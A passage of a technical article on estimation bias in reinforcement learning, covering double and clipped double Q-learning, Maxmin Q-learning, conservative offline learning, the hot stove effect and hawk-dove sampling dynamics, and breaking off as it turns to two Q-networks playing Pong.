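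Zhu and Rigotti prove that an idealized version of this estimator always lies, on average, between the double estimator and the single one, and that some β makes it unbiased. The proof assumes that the estimates are independent, which isn't true of successive updates to one table, so β has to be tuned in practice. Zhu and Rigotti recommend 2 to 4. On the grid with noisy rewards, β = 2 came very close to the correct starting value, and β = 4 fell slightly below it, by much less than double Q-learning did. A deep version did at least as well as Double DQN on five Atari games, which is a small sample.

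Underestimation can also persist. *On the Estimation Bias in Double Q-Learning* (2021) shows that when the value estimates contain approximation errors, double Q-learning can have several stable end points that are not optimal. An agent that reaches one may stay there, because updates based on its low estimates produce more low estimates. The paper proposes ruling out these end points with a second value estimate, computed on a simplified model of the problem.

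### Errors that a second estimate leaves in place

Double estimators correct the bias that comes from choosing and valuing an action with the same noisy estimate, but not an error that both estimates share. In the replay buffer from the first section, the mix of old and new experience makes hawk and dove both look worth 1.2. Two tables trained on random halves of that buffer would both learn roughly those values. Whichever action the first table picked, the second would value it at about 1.2, although the better action, dove, is now worth 0.8. More data from the same buffer wouldn't change this.

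Splitting the data doesn't add information. Ten tries of hawk at the mixed equilibrium give one estimate with a typical error of about 1.1, while two sets of five give two estimates with typical errors of about 1.5 each. If the agent has never fought, both tables still hold their starting values for fighting, so comparing them reveals nothing about its true value.

The convergence proof assumes fixed outcome probabilities, and the experiments above all used environments that don't adapt to the agent, so neither covers a rival that learns. Splitting the updates also makes each table slower to follow a change in the rival's behavior. At a fixed learning rate of 0.1, ten fights after such a change, a Q-learner's estimate for fighting still gives a weight of 0.35 to its value before the change. In double Q-learning, each table gets about five of those updates, so the weight is about 0.6. Doubling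 the learning rate to 0.2 lowers it to about 0.33 but makes the tables noisier. If the rival has become more aggressive, the double Q-learner will overvalue fighting for longer, even though the way it chooses the next action avoids maximization bias.

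## Pessimistic estimators: taking the lowest estimate and penalising thin data

The double estimator underestimates only as a side effect of splitting the data, whereas other methods lower their estimates on purpose. The best-known of these came from work on actor-critic methods, which can have maximization bias even though they never pick the highest entry from a list of estimates.

### How a policy finds its critic's errors

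An actor-critic method trains two networks, an actor, which is the policy, and a critic, which estimates action values. It suits problems with continuous actions, such as the force on a robot's joint, where the agent can't list its options and compare them. In the simplest version, the actor outputs one action for each state, and every update shifts that action slightly in the direction that raises the critic's estimate. Ordinary policy gradient methods don't search the critic for a higher estimate.

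Repeatedly shifting the action toward higher estimates has much the same effect as taking a maximum. Suppose the action is x, the probability of fighting, and the rival fights with probability 0.4, so every x is worth 1.2 in a single meeting. If the critic is slightly wrong and values x at 1.2 + 0.5(x − 0.4), the actor moves to x = 1, which the critic values at 1.5. If the error slopes the other way, the actor moves to x = 0, which the critic values at 1.4. When the two slopes are equally likely, the critic's errors average zero at every x, but it overestimates the action the actor ends up with by 0.25 on average.

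Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, proved a general version of this. They compared two sufficiently small updates to the same policy, the first following the learned critic and the second following the true action values. The critic's estimate is at least as high for the first updated policy as for the second, but the first policy's true value is no higher than the second's. So if the critic does not undervalue the second policy on average, it must overvalue the first.

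To check whether this happens in practice, they trained DDPG, a standard actor-critic agent, on two simulated walking robots. They compared the critic's average estimate over 10,000 states with the discounted reward the policy earned over 1,000 episodes, and the critic's estimates were clearly too high on both robots. A feedback loop can make the overestimation worse, because the policy chooses poor actions more often when the critic overvalues them, and the critic then bootstraps from those actions.

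### Clipped double Q-learning

The corrections from the last section did little in actor-critic methods. In Double DQN, the current network and its older copy were nearly the same because the actor changes so slowly. Full double Q-learning, with two actors and two critics, reduced the overestimation but did not eliminate it. The two critics are not independent, because they learn from the same replay buffer and supply each other's targets, and in some states the second critic's estimate is even higher than the first's.

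Fujimoto and colleagues therefore used the lower of the two estimates:

y = r + γ min(Q₁(s′, a′), Q₂(s′, a′))

Here a′ is the action the policy takes in s′. Suppose a′ is fighting, and the first critic, which trains the actor, estimates its value at 12.5. If the second critic's estimate is 11.4, double Q-learning and the clipped version both use 11.4. If the second critic's estimate is 13, double Q-learning uses 13 and the clipped version uses 12.5. Döring and colleagues write both methods as corrections to the ordinary target. Double Q-learning adds the second estimate minus the first, and the clipped version adds this difference only when it is negative. Nagarajan and colleagues also stress that the clipped method differs substantially from double Q-learning, despite its name.

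The full algorithm, TD3, has one actor, two critics and a slowly changing copy of each network. It works as follows.

1. Act with a little random noise added to the actor's choice, and store the step in a replay buffer.
2. Draw 100 stored steps. For each one, take the next action from the copied actor and add a little noise to it, so that a narrow spike in the critic's estimates has less effect.
3. Value that action with both copied critics, and build the target from the lower value.
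4. Train both critics toward this one target.
5. After every second critic update, adjust the actor to raise the first critic's estimate, and move all the copies 0.5% of the way toward the current networks.

The researchers also tested TD3 with the minimum removed and everything else kept, and with the double Q-learning target in place of the minimum. The table gives average scores over ten runs of a million steps each.

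| Simulated robot | TD3 | Without the minimum | Double Q-learning instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 4,185 | 850 | 2,446 |
| Walker2d | 4,565 | 2,579 | 3,100 |
| Hopper | 3,305 | 1,837 | 1,774 |
| HalfCheetah | 9,533 | 9,793 | 9,434 |

In TD3, taking the minimum estimate (clipping) raised the score almost fivefold on Ant and by about 80% on Walker2d and Hopper, but made no real difference on HalfCheetah. Adding it to the basic agent without TD3's other changes lowered the HalfCheetah score from 8,401 to 6,470. Döring and colleagues later confirmed that clipping is strong on such tasks. Their double estimator, which adjusts its correction from state to state, beat the unclipped alternatives but scored far below the clipped one.

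Taking the minimum can make the estimates too low. Fujimoto and colleagues considered this far less harmful than overestimation, since the policy avoids undervalued actions and so keeps their errors from spreading to other states. But an agent that avoids an action gathers no new evidence about it, so the estimate can stay too low.

### Averages and minimums over many estimates

With more than two estimates, an agent can average them or take the lowest. Averaging N estimates before taking the maximum divides their independent errors by √N. With ten equally good actions and normal errors with a standard deviation of 1, the maximum is too high by an average of 1.54 with one estimate, 0.77 with four and 0.39 with sixteen. The overestimate never reaches zero, because the averages are still noisy. Averaging does not help if the agent splits a fixed set of rewards N ways, since the average of the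 parts is the same as the average of the whole. It helps with errors that differ from one network to the next, such as those caused by random starting weights.

Taking the minimum can turn overestimation into underestimation. If N estimates have independent, zero-mean normal errors with standard deviation σ, the lowest is on average c(N) × σ below the true value, where c(N) is 0.56 for two estimates and 1.54 for ten. *UNIQ* (2026), a paper on adjustable pessimism, notes that c(N) grows roughly like √(2 ln N), so each extra estimate lowers the result by less than the one before. Because the shortfall is proportional to σ, taking the minimum penalises actions most when their estimates disagree most. It therefore penalises hawk more than dove if their payoffs are the main source of error.

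Maxmin Q-learning, which Lan, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *Maxmin Q-learning*, introduced, applies the minimum to ordinary Q-learning. For each next action it takes the lowest of N estimates, and then it takes the highest of those:

r + γ max over a′ of [ min over i of Qᵢ(s′, a′) ]

In the last section's two tables, A values fighting at 12.5 and yielding at 11.8, and B values them at 11.4 and 12.0. The method takes the lower estimate for each action, 11.4 for fighting and 11.8 for yielding, and uses the higher of the two, 11.8. After a fight with a reward of −3, the target is −3 + 0.9 × 11.8 = 7.62, between double Q-learning's 7.26 and Q-learning's 8.25. The agent also uses these minimums to choose its actions, and it trains each table on different random samples from the replay buffer to keep the estimates nearly independent.

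Lan and colleagues calculated the bias for the case Thrun and Schwartz had studied, in which M actions are equally good and errors are spread evenly between −τ and τ. The bias in the target is γτ(1 − 2t), where t is the product of k/(k + 1/N) for k from 1 to M. When N = 1, this is Thrun and Schwartz's formula. The values below are for τ = 1, before multiplying by γ.

| Number of estimates (N) | Two actions | Ten actions |
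|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.33 | +0.82 |
| 2 | −0.07 | +0.46 |
| 3 | −0.29 | +0.19 |
| 4 | −0.42 | about 0 |
| 8 | −0.67 | −0.40 |

With two actions, as in the hawk-dove game, taking the lowest of two estimates makes the target almost exactly right, and adding a third makes it clearly too low. With ten actions, the right number of estimates is four. A negative bias compounds through bootstrapping just as a positive one does. At γ = 0.95 with two actions, the steady-state error is about +6.3 for Q-learning, −1.3 with two estimates and −8.0 with four.

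These figures are for a fixed τ. If the N estimates have to share a fixed amount of data, each one is noisier and τ grows with √N. The bias for two actions and four estimates is then −0.84, twice the value in the table. Waltz and Okhrin consider splitting the data a serious drawback, and note that N offers only coarse control because it must be a whole number.

Their alternative, the T-Estimator, finds the action with the highest estimate, uses a statistical test to discard every action whose estimate is significantly lower, and averages the remaining estimates. Suppose an agent estimates hawk at 1.9 with a typical error of 1.1, and dove at 1.0 with a typical error of 0.3. At a significance level of 10%, the gap is not significant, and the estimator returns the average, 1.45. At 25% it discards dove and returns 1.9. At 50% it always returns the ordinary maximum, and lower levels give lower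 results, so a designer can adjust the bias continuously. Waltz and Okhrin also describe a version that sets the level during training by comparing the estimates with rewards from test episodes.

REDQ, a 2021 method for continuous control, trains a set of critics, typically ten, but builds each target from the lower of two critics' estimates, with the two chosen at random, so adding critics doesn't make it more pessimistic. Werge, Wu and colleagues (2025) object in *Adaptive Ensemble Aggregation for Actor-Critics* that a small random subset leaves noise in the target that a larger ensemble can't remove.

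### When overestimation helps

Lan and colleagues also ran an experiment to find out when upward or downward bias is useful. An agent starts in state A. Going right ends the episode with a reward of 0. Going left leads to state B, where each of eight actions ends the episode with a noisy reward, drawn uniformly from within 1 of a set average. That average was +0.1 in one version and −0.1 in the other, according to the labels on the results, although the paper's text gives +1 and −1. The researchers ran each method 5,000 times and compared how often it went left with how often the best epsilon-greedy policy would.

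Taking the maximum overvalues B, which draws the agent left. When B was worth visiting, Q-learning found the best policy fastest. Maxmin Q-learning with two to eight estimates made progress toward it, while double Q-learning settled on a worse policy because its estimates were too low. When B was not worth visiting, every method found the best policy, and double Q-learning found it fastest, followed by Maxmin Q-learning with the larger numbers of estimates.

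So the same bias helped in one case and hurt in the other, depending on whether the noisy region was better than the alternative. An agent that doesn't know which region is better can't choose the right bias in advance.

Tests on larger problems gave a similarly mixed picture. In seven simple video games and control tasks, a deep version of Maxmin Q-learning did as well as or better than the other methods when the researchers chose the best N for each task from between two and nine. In the three tasks where its final scores were clearly better, it learned more slowly at first. On two of those tasks, the agent learned faster with a small N but ended with a lower score.

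### Learning from a fixed log

In all of these experiments the agent keeps acting, so it sometimes tries an action it overvalues and finds that the reward is lower than expected. Offline reinforcement learning removes this check, because the agent learns from a fixed log of someone else's behavior, such as records of past driving, and can't try actions itself.

If the log comes from a player who nearly always yielded, it contains many rewards for yielding and hardly any for fighting, so the critic's estimate for fighting is based on very little data. If that estimate is too high, the learned policy shifts toward fighting, and the error enters the targets for other states. More training on the same log does not correct it.

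In *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020) compared soft actor-critic (SAC) with plain copying of the logged actions. SAC is a widely used method that already takes the lower of two critics' estimates. Both methods learned from logs that an expert policy had produced for three simulated robots. On a scale where 0 is random behavior and 100 is expert behavior, copying scored between 107 and 126, and SAC scored between −2 and 1. SAC's actor had moved away from the expert's behavior toward actions that the critic overvalued.

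Their method, conservative Q-learning (CQL), adds a penalty to the critic's training. The critic still learns to match its targets, but it also has to keep its estimates low for the actions the new policy favors and high for the actions in the log. With a table of values, the effect of one update is exact:

new estimate = target − α (π(a)/β(a) − 1)

Here π(a) is how often the new policy takes the action, β(a) is how often the action appears in the log, and α sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose 90% of the logged actions are yielding and 10% are fighting, the new policy fights half the time, and α is 0.1. The estimate for fighting drops by 0.1 × (5 − 1) = 0.4, and the estimate for yielding rises by about 0.04. Averaged over the new policy's choices, the estimate drops by about 0.18.

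Kumar and colleagues prove that, with high probability and a large enough α, in every state that appears in the log the new policy's estimated value is no higher than its true value. This guarantee covers the policy's average over its actions, so the estimate for a single action can still be too high, as it is in this example for yielding in a one-off meeting. A simpler version of the penalty, without the −1, gives a lower bound for every action separately, but its estimates are lower overall.

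The proof assumes that the log contains every action at least occasionally in each of its states. The exact version applies to tables of values. The researchers extend it to linear models and to a simplified theory of neural networks, but leave a rigorous treatment of deep networks to future work. For the complete algorithm, in which the policy changes along with the critic, the proof also requires the policy to change slowly. The bound applies to the environment that produced the log, so it can fail once a rival changes its behavior.

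The bound held for deep networks in the researchers' test, which compared predicted with actual returns on three logs from the Hopper robot. CQL's predictions were too low by 43, 11 and 7, and the simpler version's were too low by 151, 23 and 157. The minimum of several critics was too high on all three logs. On the third, the minimum of two critics was too high by 26 trillion, and the minimum of twenty was still too high by 885,000. Taking the lowest of several estimates doesn't prevent overestimation if all of them are far too high for an action that the log doesn't contain.

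*UNIQ* describes two later offline learning methods that still take the lowest of the critics' estimates. SAC-N trains more critics. EDAC also penalizes the critics for responding alike to small changes in the action, so that their estimates differ more for actions the log doesn't contain.

### Too much pessimism

A lower bound is useful only if it is close to the true value, since an estimate of minus a million could also be a lower bound. CQL's estimate falls further below the true value the more the new policy departs from the logged behaviour. In the example above, CQL subtracts 0.011 from the estimated value of a policy that always yields and 0.9 from that of one that always fights. The agent would therefore prefer to yield even if fighting were better by half a point.

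This becomes a problem when the log is mostly bad behavior. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) mixed expert data with random data for two simulated robots, and found that CQL's score fell as the random share grew. CQL penalizes a good policy heavily when the log is mostly random, because the policy differs greatly from the logged behavior. The paper proposes limiting how far the new policy may depart from that behavior, and a designer can loosen the limit.

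For agents that gather their own data, the main concern is that low estimates discourage exploration. Mastikhina, Sreenivas and Castro (2025) encountered this problem in *Optimistic critics can empower small actors* when they shrank SAC's actor to as little as 1% of its usual size, which would reduce the computation needed to run it on a robot. Scores dropped, and the small network's limited capacity did not fully explain why. A full-size actor that learned from the small actor's data also did badly, and the smallest actor generally improved when it learned from the full-size actor's data. The small actors were collecting poor data, and their actions varied less.

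The researchers attributed the small actors' poor performance to the low estimates that come from taking the minimum of two critics. Replacing the minimum with the average or even the maximum raised the small actors' scores, on one task above those of the full-size actor with the minimum. The effect was weaker for agents that learned from images. These gains are better evidence that pessimism held the small actors back than the direct evidence of underestimation. For that, the researchers compared the critics' estimates with those of the full-size agent instead of with actual returns, but a worse policy earns less, so its values should be lower even if the critics are accurate.

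Larger ensembles can also cause trouble. *DF-ExpEnse* (2026) reports that a baseline method for fine-tuning control policies seemed to collapse on the Walker task when it used ten critics instead of the default two for that task. The other settings stayed the same, but the paper does not isolate the cause, so excess pessimism is only one possible explanation. In the same paper, using the average of the critics' estimates instead of the minimum made no substantial difference to how well the agent rated actions for exploration.

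Recent methods try to adjust the pessimism during training. Werge and colleagues estimate a value as

average of the critics + κ × their disagreement

where the disagreement is the average absolute difference between pairs of critics. A negative κ is pessimistic and a positive one is optimistic. With two critics, κ = −0.5 gives exactly the minimum that TD3 uses. The method learns one κ for the critics' targets and another for the estimate that the actor tries to raise. When the critics' current estimates are mostly above their targets, it raises the κ in the targets, and when they are mostly below, it lowers it.

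In their experiments, κ quickly became negative for the critics' targets and stayed near or above zero for the actor, so training settled on cautious targets and an actor that was free to explore. The method beat REDQ on most of 14 simulated control tasks. Its convergence proof is much narrower than this result, because it requires κ in the targets to stay close to zero. With ten critics and γ = 0.99, κ must be within about ±0.009, so the proof covers only slight departures from a plain average.

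## Which actions are overvalued: rarely tried and high-variance choices

A penalty for thin data makes sense if the largest overestimates fall on actions that the agent has seldom tried or whose payoffs vary a lot. Part of the argument that they do is that the estimates for these actions have larger errors. The average of n independent payoffs with standard deviation σ has a typical error of σ/√n, so the error grows with the spread of the payoffs and shrinks with the number of tries. In the hawk-dove game, against a rival who fights 40% of the time, the typical error in hawk's average payoff is 1.7 after four tries, which is larger than dove's after one.

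Maximization bias arises because picking the highest estimate favors upward errors. When several actions have similar true values, the agent tends to pick one with a large upward error, and only noisy or rarely tried actions have large errors. How long the overestimate lasts depends on what the agent does next.

### Four tries of hawk

Suppose no meeting affects later ones, so an action's value is its average payoff. The agent has played dove against this rival hundreds of times, and its estimate is close to the true value of 1.2. Hawk is also worth 1.2, but the agent has played it only four times, so its estimate depends on how often the rival happened to yield in those four meetings.

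| Times the rival yielded | Chance | Estimate for hawk | Greedy choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 13.0% | 4.00 | Hawk |
| 3 | 34.6% | 2.25 | Hawk |
| 2 | 34.6% | 0.50 | Dove |
| 1 | 15.4% | −1.25 | Dove |
| 0 | 2.6% | −3.00 | Dove |

A greedy agent picks hawk 47.5% of the time, and those agents value hawk at 2.73 on average, which is 1.53 too high. Otherwise it picks dove and values it correctly. The highest estimate therefore averages 1.93, which is 0.73 too high, and all of that excess comes from the agents that picked hawk.

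Reversing the roles shows how much of this overestimation is due to hawk's variance. If the agent knows hawk's value and has tried dove four times, it still picks dove in 47.5% of cases, but then values it at only 1.64. Hawk's two payoffs are 7 apart and dove's are 2 apart, so the same luck produces an error three and a half times as large for hawk. More tries reduce the overestimate slowly. After forty tries of hawk, the agent still picks it 44% of the time and then values it at about 1.69, so ten times as much data cuts the excess to about a third of what it was.

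Noise can also hide a real difference. If the rival fights 60% of the time, hawk is worth −0.2 and dove 0.8. After four tries of hawk, 18% of greedy agents still prefer it, valuing it at 2.50 on average.

### The hot stove effect

The agents that turned hawk down underestimate it. Their estimates average −0.18, which is 1.38 too low. At this point their error cancels the overestimate among agents that picked hawk, so the average over all agents is exactly hawk's true value of 1.2. But only the agents that picked hawk go on fighting, collect new payoffs and learn more about it.

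Suppose the agents that chose hawk fight six more times. Their estimate for hawk falls to 1.81 on average, because the six new payoffs average 1.2 and dilute the lucky early ones. The other agents' estimate for hawk is still −0.18. Over all agents, the estimate for hawk now averages 0.76, which is below its true value. But the estimate for the action each agent is playing averages 1.49, which is above the true value.

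Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called the underestimation side of this bias the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that sits on a hot stove lid will never sit on a cold one either. They argued that people and organizations can look averse to risk and change simply because they repeat what has worked. Such learning is biased against risky and new alternatives, since both are more likely to look worse at first than they are.

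Without exploration, every greedy agent in the example eventually stops playing hawk. The running total of hawk's payoffs, minus 1.2 each, rises by 2.8 when the rival yields and falls by 4.2 when it fights, and these changes average zero. The total is therefore a random walk with no drift, which eventually falls below its starting point. The agent then switches to dove, and its estimate for hawk stops changing.

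If fighting is better, the total drifts upward and many agents stay with it, but some still drop out. Against a rival who fights 20% of the time, hawk is worth 2.6 and dove 1.6, yet 18% of agents reject hawk after four tries, the same share that wrongly preferred hawk against the more aggressive rival. Unlike agents that wrongly yield, those that wrongly fight will discover their mistake, because they meet the rival's resistance again.

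In *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, Denrell (2024) showed that an agent can underestimate an action without avoiding it altogether, if it tries the action less after bad results. In his example, the payoffs are normal with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A learner observes two payoffs, then ten more if their average is positive and one more if it is not. The learner's final average is −0.141 on average, and 58.7% of learners end up below 0. This happens because fewer payoffs follow a bad start, so it keeps more weight in the final average. If the first two payoffs average 1, they make up two of twelve observations, and the expected final average is 1/6. If they average −1, they make up two of three, and the expected final average is −2/3.

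With a standard deviation of 5, the average is −0.705, five times as far off. In the hawk-dove game, the same rule means trying an action twice, then ten more times if the first two tries average above 1.2 and once more otherwise. This leaves hawk's average at about 0.70, which is 0.50 too low, while dove's is only 0.14 too low.

Denrell proved the downward bias for any payoff distribution, as long as a better first average always leads to more tries. The bias also occurs in a learner with a fixed learning rate if its starting estimate is correct. A Bayesian learner, which takes sample size into account, makes estimates that are correct on average over all the options it might face. Most Bayesian learners still end up with estimates that are too low. In one simulation with noisy payoffs, 57.7% estimated the option was worth less than the average option. The bias fades as the number of tries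 grows, so it matters most for actions the agent has rarely taken.

Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, proved a similar result for greedy and epsilon-greedy choice among several options. It relies on two properties of the choice rule. A higher average never makes the rule less likely to pick an option, and the payoffs of an option that it passes over don't affect which of the others it picks. They also worked out the size of the bias in a tiny case. Two options each pay 1 or 0, with chances μ₁ and μ₂ of paying 1. A learner tries each once, then gives the third try to whichever did better, or to the first if they tied. The average for the first option is then too low by

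½ μ₁(1 − μ₁) μ₂

The term μ₁(1 − μ₁) is the variance of the first option's payoff, so an agent tends to overvalue high-variance actions when it picks them and undervalue them when it drops them.

There is also evidence of the effect in people. *Hot Stove Effect*, an overview of this research, cites experiments in which people took fewer risks as they gained experience, because they were increasingly likely to have had a bad result with the risky option. It also cites work on trust, in which people who wrongly believe that others can't be trusted avoid them and so never find out they are wrong. A study of company managers found that those who had worked at firms that went bankrupt or suffered other financial shocks later borrowed and invested less. This fits the hot stove effect, but bad experiences could make managers cautious for other reasons, and those experiences were not randomly assigned.

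Denrell and March noted that slower or less precise learning weakens the bias because the agent gives up on options less readily, but that the agent also stays with bad options longer. For example, if an agent fights forty times before it decides, its average estimate for hawk when it rejects it will be about 0.82 instead of −0.18. But it will also fight forty times against a rival it should have yielded to.

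### Epsilon-greedy agents come to avoid risk

Random exploration does not always remove the bias, even though it gives a rejected action another chance. Haupt and Narayanan (2022) proved in *Risk Preferences of Learning Algorithms* that, under some conditions, an epsilon-greedy agent choosing between a safe and a risky action with the same average payoff picks the safe one with a probability that approaches 1. They call such an agent perfectly risk-averse, although nobody designed it to avoid risk.

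Their theorem has three main conditions. First, the share of random choices, ε, must shrink toward zero slowly enough that the agent explores infinitely often, as it does if ε = 1/t at step t. Second, the best action must have a fixed payoff. Third, all other actions must have payoffs spread symmetrically and continuously around their averages, though the result also holds for payoffs of +1 or −1 with equal chances. The agent estimates each action's value as the plain average of its past payoffs.

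The proof tracks the running total of the risky action's payoffs, with the safe payoff set to 0. The agent ranks the risky action first exactly when this total is above 0. It then takes the risky action almost every time, so the total changes quickly. When the total is below 0, the agent takes the risky action only when it explores, so the total rarely changes. The total therefore tends to stay below 0 for longer than it stays above 0.

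Haupt and Narayanan first show that the time since the total last crossed 0 grows without limit. A random walk stays above 0 for n steps with a probability of about 1/√(πn), or about 6% for 100 steps. Long stretches above 0 are unlikely because they contain many steps, while long stretches below 0 contain few steps and are quite ordinary.

With a fixed ε and two actions, the aversion is only partial. A random walk that moves at different speeds above and below a line settles into known proportions. The odds that the agent ranks the risky action first approach

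√( (ε/2) / (1 − ε/2) )

When the agent knows dove's value, it ranks hawk above dove about 19% of the time at ε = 0.1 and about 7% at ε = 0.01. An unbiased agent would do so half the time. Less exploration makes the agent avoid hawk more, even though the two actions are equally good.

Haupt and Narayanan used simulations to test cases outside the theorem. The agent still avoided risk when the payoffs were skewed. It also did so, though not completely, when the safe action's payoff varied, which is the case closest to the hawk-dove game, where dove's payoff also depends on the rival. In another simulation, the risky action's payoffs were spread evenly between −1 and 1.2, making it better on average than the safe payoff of 0. The agent avoided the risky action for a long time, although the theory guarantees that the agent will eventually prefer it. None of these simulations included a rival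 that learns.

One of two proposed corrections divides each payoff by the square root of the probability with which the agent chose that action. With two actions and ε = 0.1, this multiplies a payoff from an exploratory try by about 4.5 and a payoff from the preferred action by about 1.03. The rare steps taken while the total is negative become larger, by just enough that the total spreads equally fast on both sides of zero. The proof is for two actions that both average 0, one of which has a fixed payoff, and ε must shrink more slowly than 1/√t. In a simulation with a third, worse action, the correction did not work.

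Dividing by the full probability would make the estimates unbiased, but in a simulation it made the agent seek risk. Unbiased estimates don't guarantee risk-neutral choices, because the agent's choice depends on how often one action's estimate is higher than the other's, not on how much higher it is.

The other correction adds a bonus to actions that the agent has tried less, as upper confidence bound methods do. A large enough bonus restores risk neutrality among any number of equally good actions, but with a very small bonus the agent remained averse to risk.

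### Rare disasters

A small sample can fail to reveal an action's high variance. Suppose an action gains 1 with probability 0.95 and loses 30 otherwise, like a threat that nearly always works but occasionally starts a ruinous fight. Its average payoff is 0.95 − 1.50 = −0.55, so an agent that can decline for a payoff of 0 should do so. But about 60% of the time, ten tries include no loss, and the agent estimates the action's value as 1.

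The estimate is still unbiased, since the other 40% of agents have seen at least one loss and hold estimates of −2.1 or lower. But most agents overvalue the action, and they are the ones that keep taking it. A penalty based on disagreement between estimates wouldn't help much, because several estimates trained on ten identical payoffs of 1 would all come out near 1. A penalty based on the number of tries would help a little more, because ten tries is a small number whatever the payoffs were.

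An agent that keeps choosing the action will hit the disaster after 20 more tries on average. If it learns by plain averaging and the disaster first occurs at try n, its estimate becomes 1 − 31/n, which is still positive if n is above 31. About a fifth of agents go 31 tries without a disaster, and they keep choosing the action even after the first one.

An agent with a learning rate of 0.1 reacts more strongly. A single loss lowers its estimate from 1 to −2.1, and it stops choosing the action. The hot stove effect protects the agent here, because the action really is bad. If the agent explores, though, the protection wears off. Eleven exploratory tries in a row without a loss, which have a 57% chance, reduce the loss's effect enough to bring the estimate back above 0, and the agent takes up the action again.

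### Hawks and doves who judge by small samples

These examples all keep the rival's behavior fixed. *Sampling Dynamics and Stable Mixing in Hawk–Dove Games* (Arigapudi, Heller and Schreiber, 2022) models two very large populations that both respond, such as buyers and sellers haggling over houses. Members of one population meet random members of the other and play hawk or dove. Occasionally, a newcomer replaces an existing member, looks at a small sample of past play, and permanently chooses an action.

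The researchers studied two ways of judging a sample. In action sampling, the newcomer looks at what k opponents did and plays the best reply. In payoff sampling, it picks whichever action has the higher average payoff, based on k plays of hawk and k plays of dove. Payoff sampling is close to what the greedy agent does in the four-try example, except that the newcomer has equally little evidence for both actions.

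If newcomers always chose the better action, the populations would end up at one of the pure equilibria, where one side fights and the other yields. Small samples can undo this. Take the payoffs from the first section and k = 2, and suppose nearly all buyers fight and nearly all sellers yield. A new seller whose two trials of fighting include one rare yielding buyer gets a total of 4 − 3 = 1 from them. Its two trials of yielding, both against fighters, give 0, so it fights. A new buyer who sees one rare fighting seller makes the opposite change. With two observations per action, the share of newcomers who see a rare action is about twice the share of the population who play it, so deviations multiply and the convention breaks down.

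From there, both populations move until about 42% of each side fights, slightly more than the 40% at the mixed equilibrium. With k = 3, a single lucky win no longer outweighs two losses (4 − 6 = −2), and the convention in which one side fights and the other yields is stable. In this game, one extra observation can therefore make the difference between frequent fights and none.

Larger prizes make the mixed state more robust. The researchers proved that when the prize is worth nearly as much as the cost of a fight and all newcomers use the same sample size, the mixed state is stable for any sample size below 20. They also computed the outcome for 360 combinations of prize and sample sizes. Under payoff sampling, about 40% led to the symmetric mixed state and about 50% to the pure equilibria. Under action sampling, 90% led to the pure equilibria.

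Small samples can also make agents less aggressive. For sample sizes up to five and large prizes, between 50% and 68% of agents fight in the stable mixed state, whereas 95% would fight at the mixed equilibrium of a game with a prize of 95% of the cost. Sampling errors push the share of agents who fight toward half, so there are more fights than under a pure equilibrium and fewer than at such a mixed one.

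The model has no bootstrapping, and its newcomers never revise their choice, so a newcomer misled by a lucky sample stays misled. In earlier laboratory experiments, participants saw the exact average payoff of each action and settled into one side fighting and the other yielding. Arigapudi and colleagues use the model to predict that, for suitable payoffs, fights would persist in an experiment where participants saw only their own opponent's behavior.

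### Which bias wins

Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, put the two biases into one framework. For a single option, fixed in advance, the bias of the average payoff is

− Cov(average, number of tries) / (expected number of tries)

If good results lead an agent to try an action more often, the covariance between the number of tries and the average reward is positive, and the average is biased low. This is the hot stove effect. Picking the action with the highest average biases the estimate upward, as does stopping as soon as the results look good. When all three happen together, the net bias can be positive or negative.

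Stopping early can produce a large error. An agent that fights until its first win and then averages its results will estimate, on average, that a rival who yields 60% of the time yields 77% of the time, so it will value hawk at about 2.36 when hawk is worth 1.2. Shin and colleagues also proved that one well-known method for finding the best of several options, which samples promising options more and stops once one has far more tries than the rest, always overestimates the option it reports. In that method, the upward bias from stopping and choosing outweighs the downward bias that each option's estimate would have at a time fixed in advance.

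These proofs concern plain averages. Bootstrapping pushes estimates upward because a Q-learning target uses only the highest estimate in the next state. The target therefore includes a hawk estimate of 2.73 but not one of −0.18. In the four-try example, the maximum is 0.73 too high on average, so at γ = 0.9 the estimate for a state that leads to this contest becomes about 0.66 too high. Further fights will correct the hawk estimate, but the earlier state's estimate improves only when the agent updates that state again.

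New trials tend to reduce the upward bias, but an agent that learns from a fixed log gets no new trials, so it keeps its estimate of 2.73 and acts on it. The log may also contain the opposite error. If it comes from an epsilon-greedy agent that stopped fighting after a few early losses, the logged average for hawk will tend to be too low, and a penalty for having few samples would lower the estimate further.

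The exploration rate determines how quickly underestimates are corrected. At ε = 0.1, an agent that prefers dove tries hawk once in twenty meetings, so it needs about 120 meetings to collect six more fights, which raise its average estimate from −0.18 to about 0.65. An agent that prefers hawk collects six fights in little more than six meetings. Overestimates therefore tend to be corrected sooner than underestimates, unless the max operation has already spread them to other states.

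All of this assumes that the agent survives a failure. If the loss of 30 in the earlier example means that the agent goes bankrupt or the rival destroys it, the agent can't lower its estimate afterwards. After ten rounds, about 60% of agents are left, and all of them have seen only gains and value the action at 1.

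## From overvalued actions to fighting between learning agents

An agent that overvalues fighting does not necessarily end up in more fights, because its rival learns too. The claim that overestimation causes conflict is a chain of five claims, and the conclusion follows only if all of them hold:

1. Agents that train together overestimate the value of their actions.
2. They overestimate fighting by more than yielding.
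3. The difference is large enough to change which action they choose.
4. Experience does not correct the estimates in time.
5. All of this is true of both sides at once.

Researchers have measured overestimation directly in agents that train together. The evidence for the other four claims is indirect, and some of it counts against them.

### Two networks playing Pong

The measurement closest to a contest comes from *Multiagent Cooperation and Competition with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues, 2015), in which two deep Q-networks played Pong against each other, each controlling one paddle and seeing only the screen. When the ball got past a paddle, that side received −1 and the other side +1, so the game was zero-sum, meaning that one player's gain was always the other's loss. After 50 training periods of 250,000 steps each, both networks played reasonably well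 and returned the ball about seven times per point.

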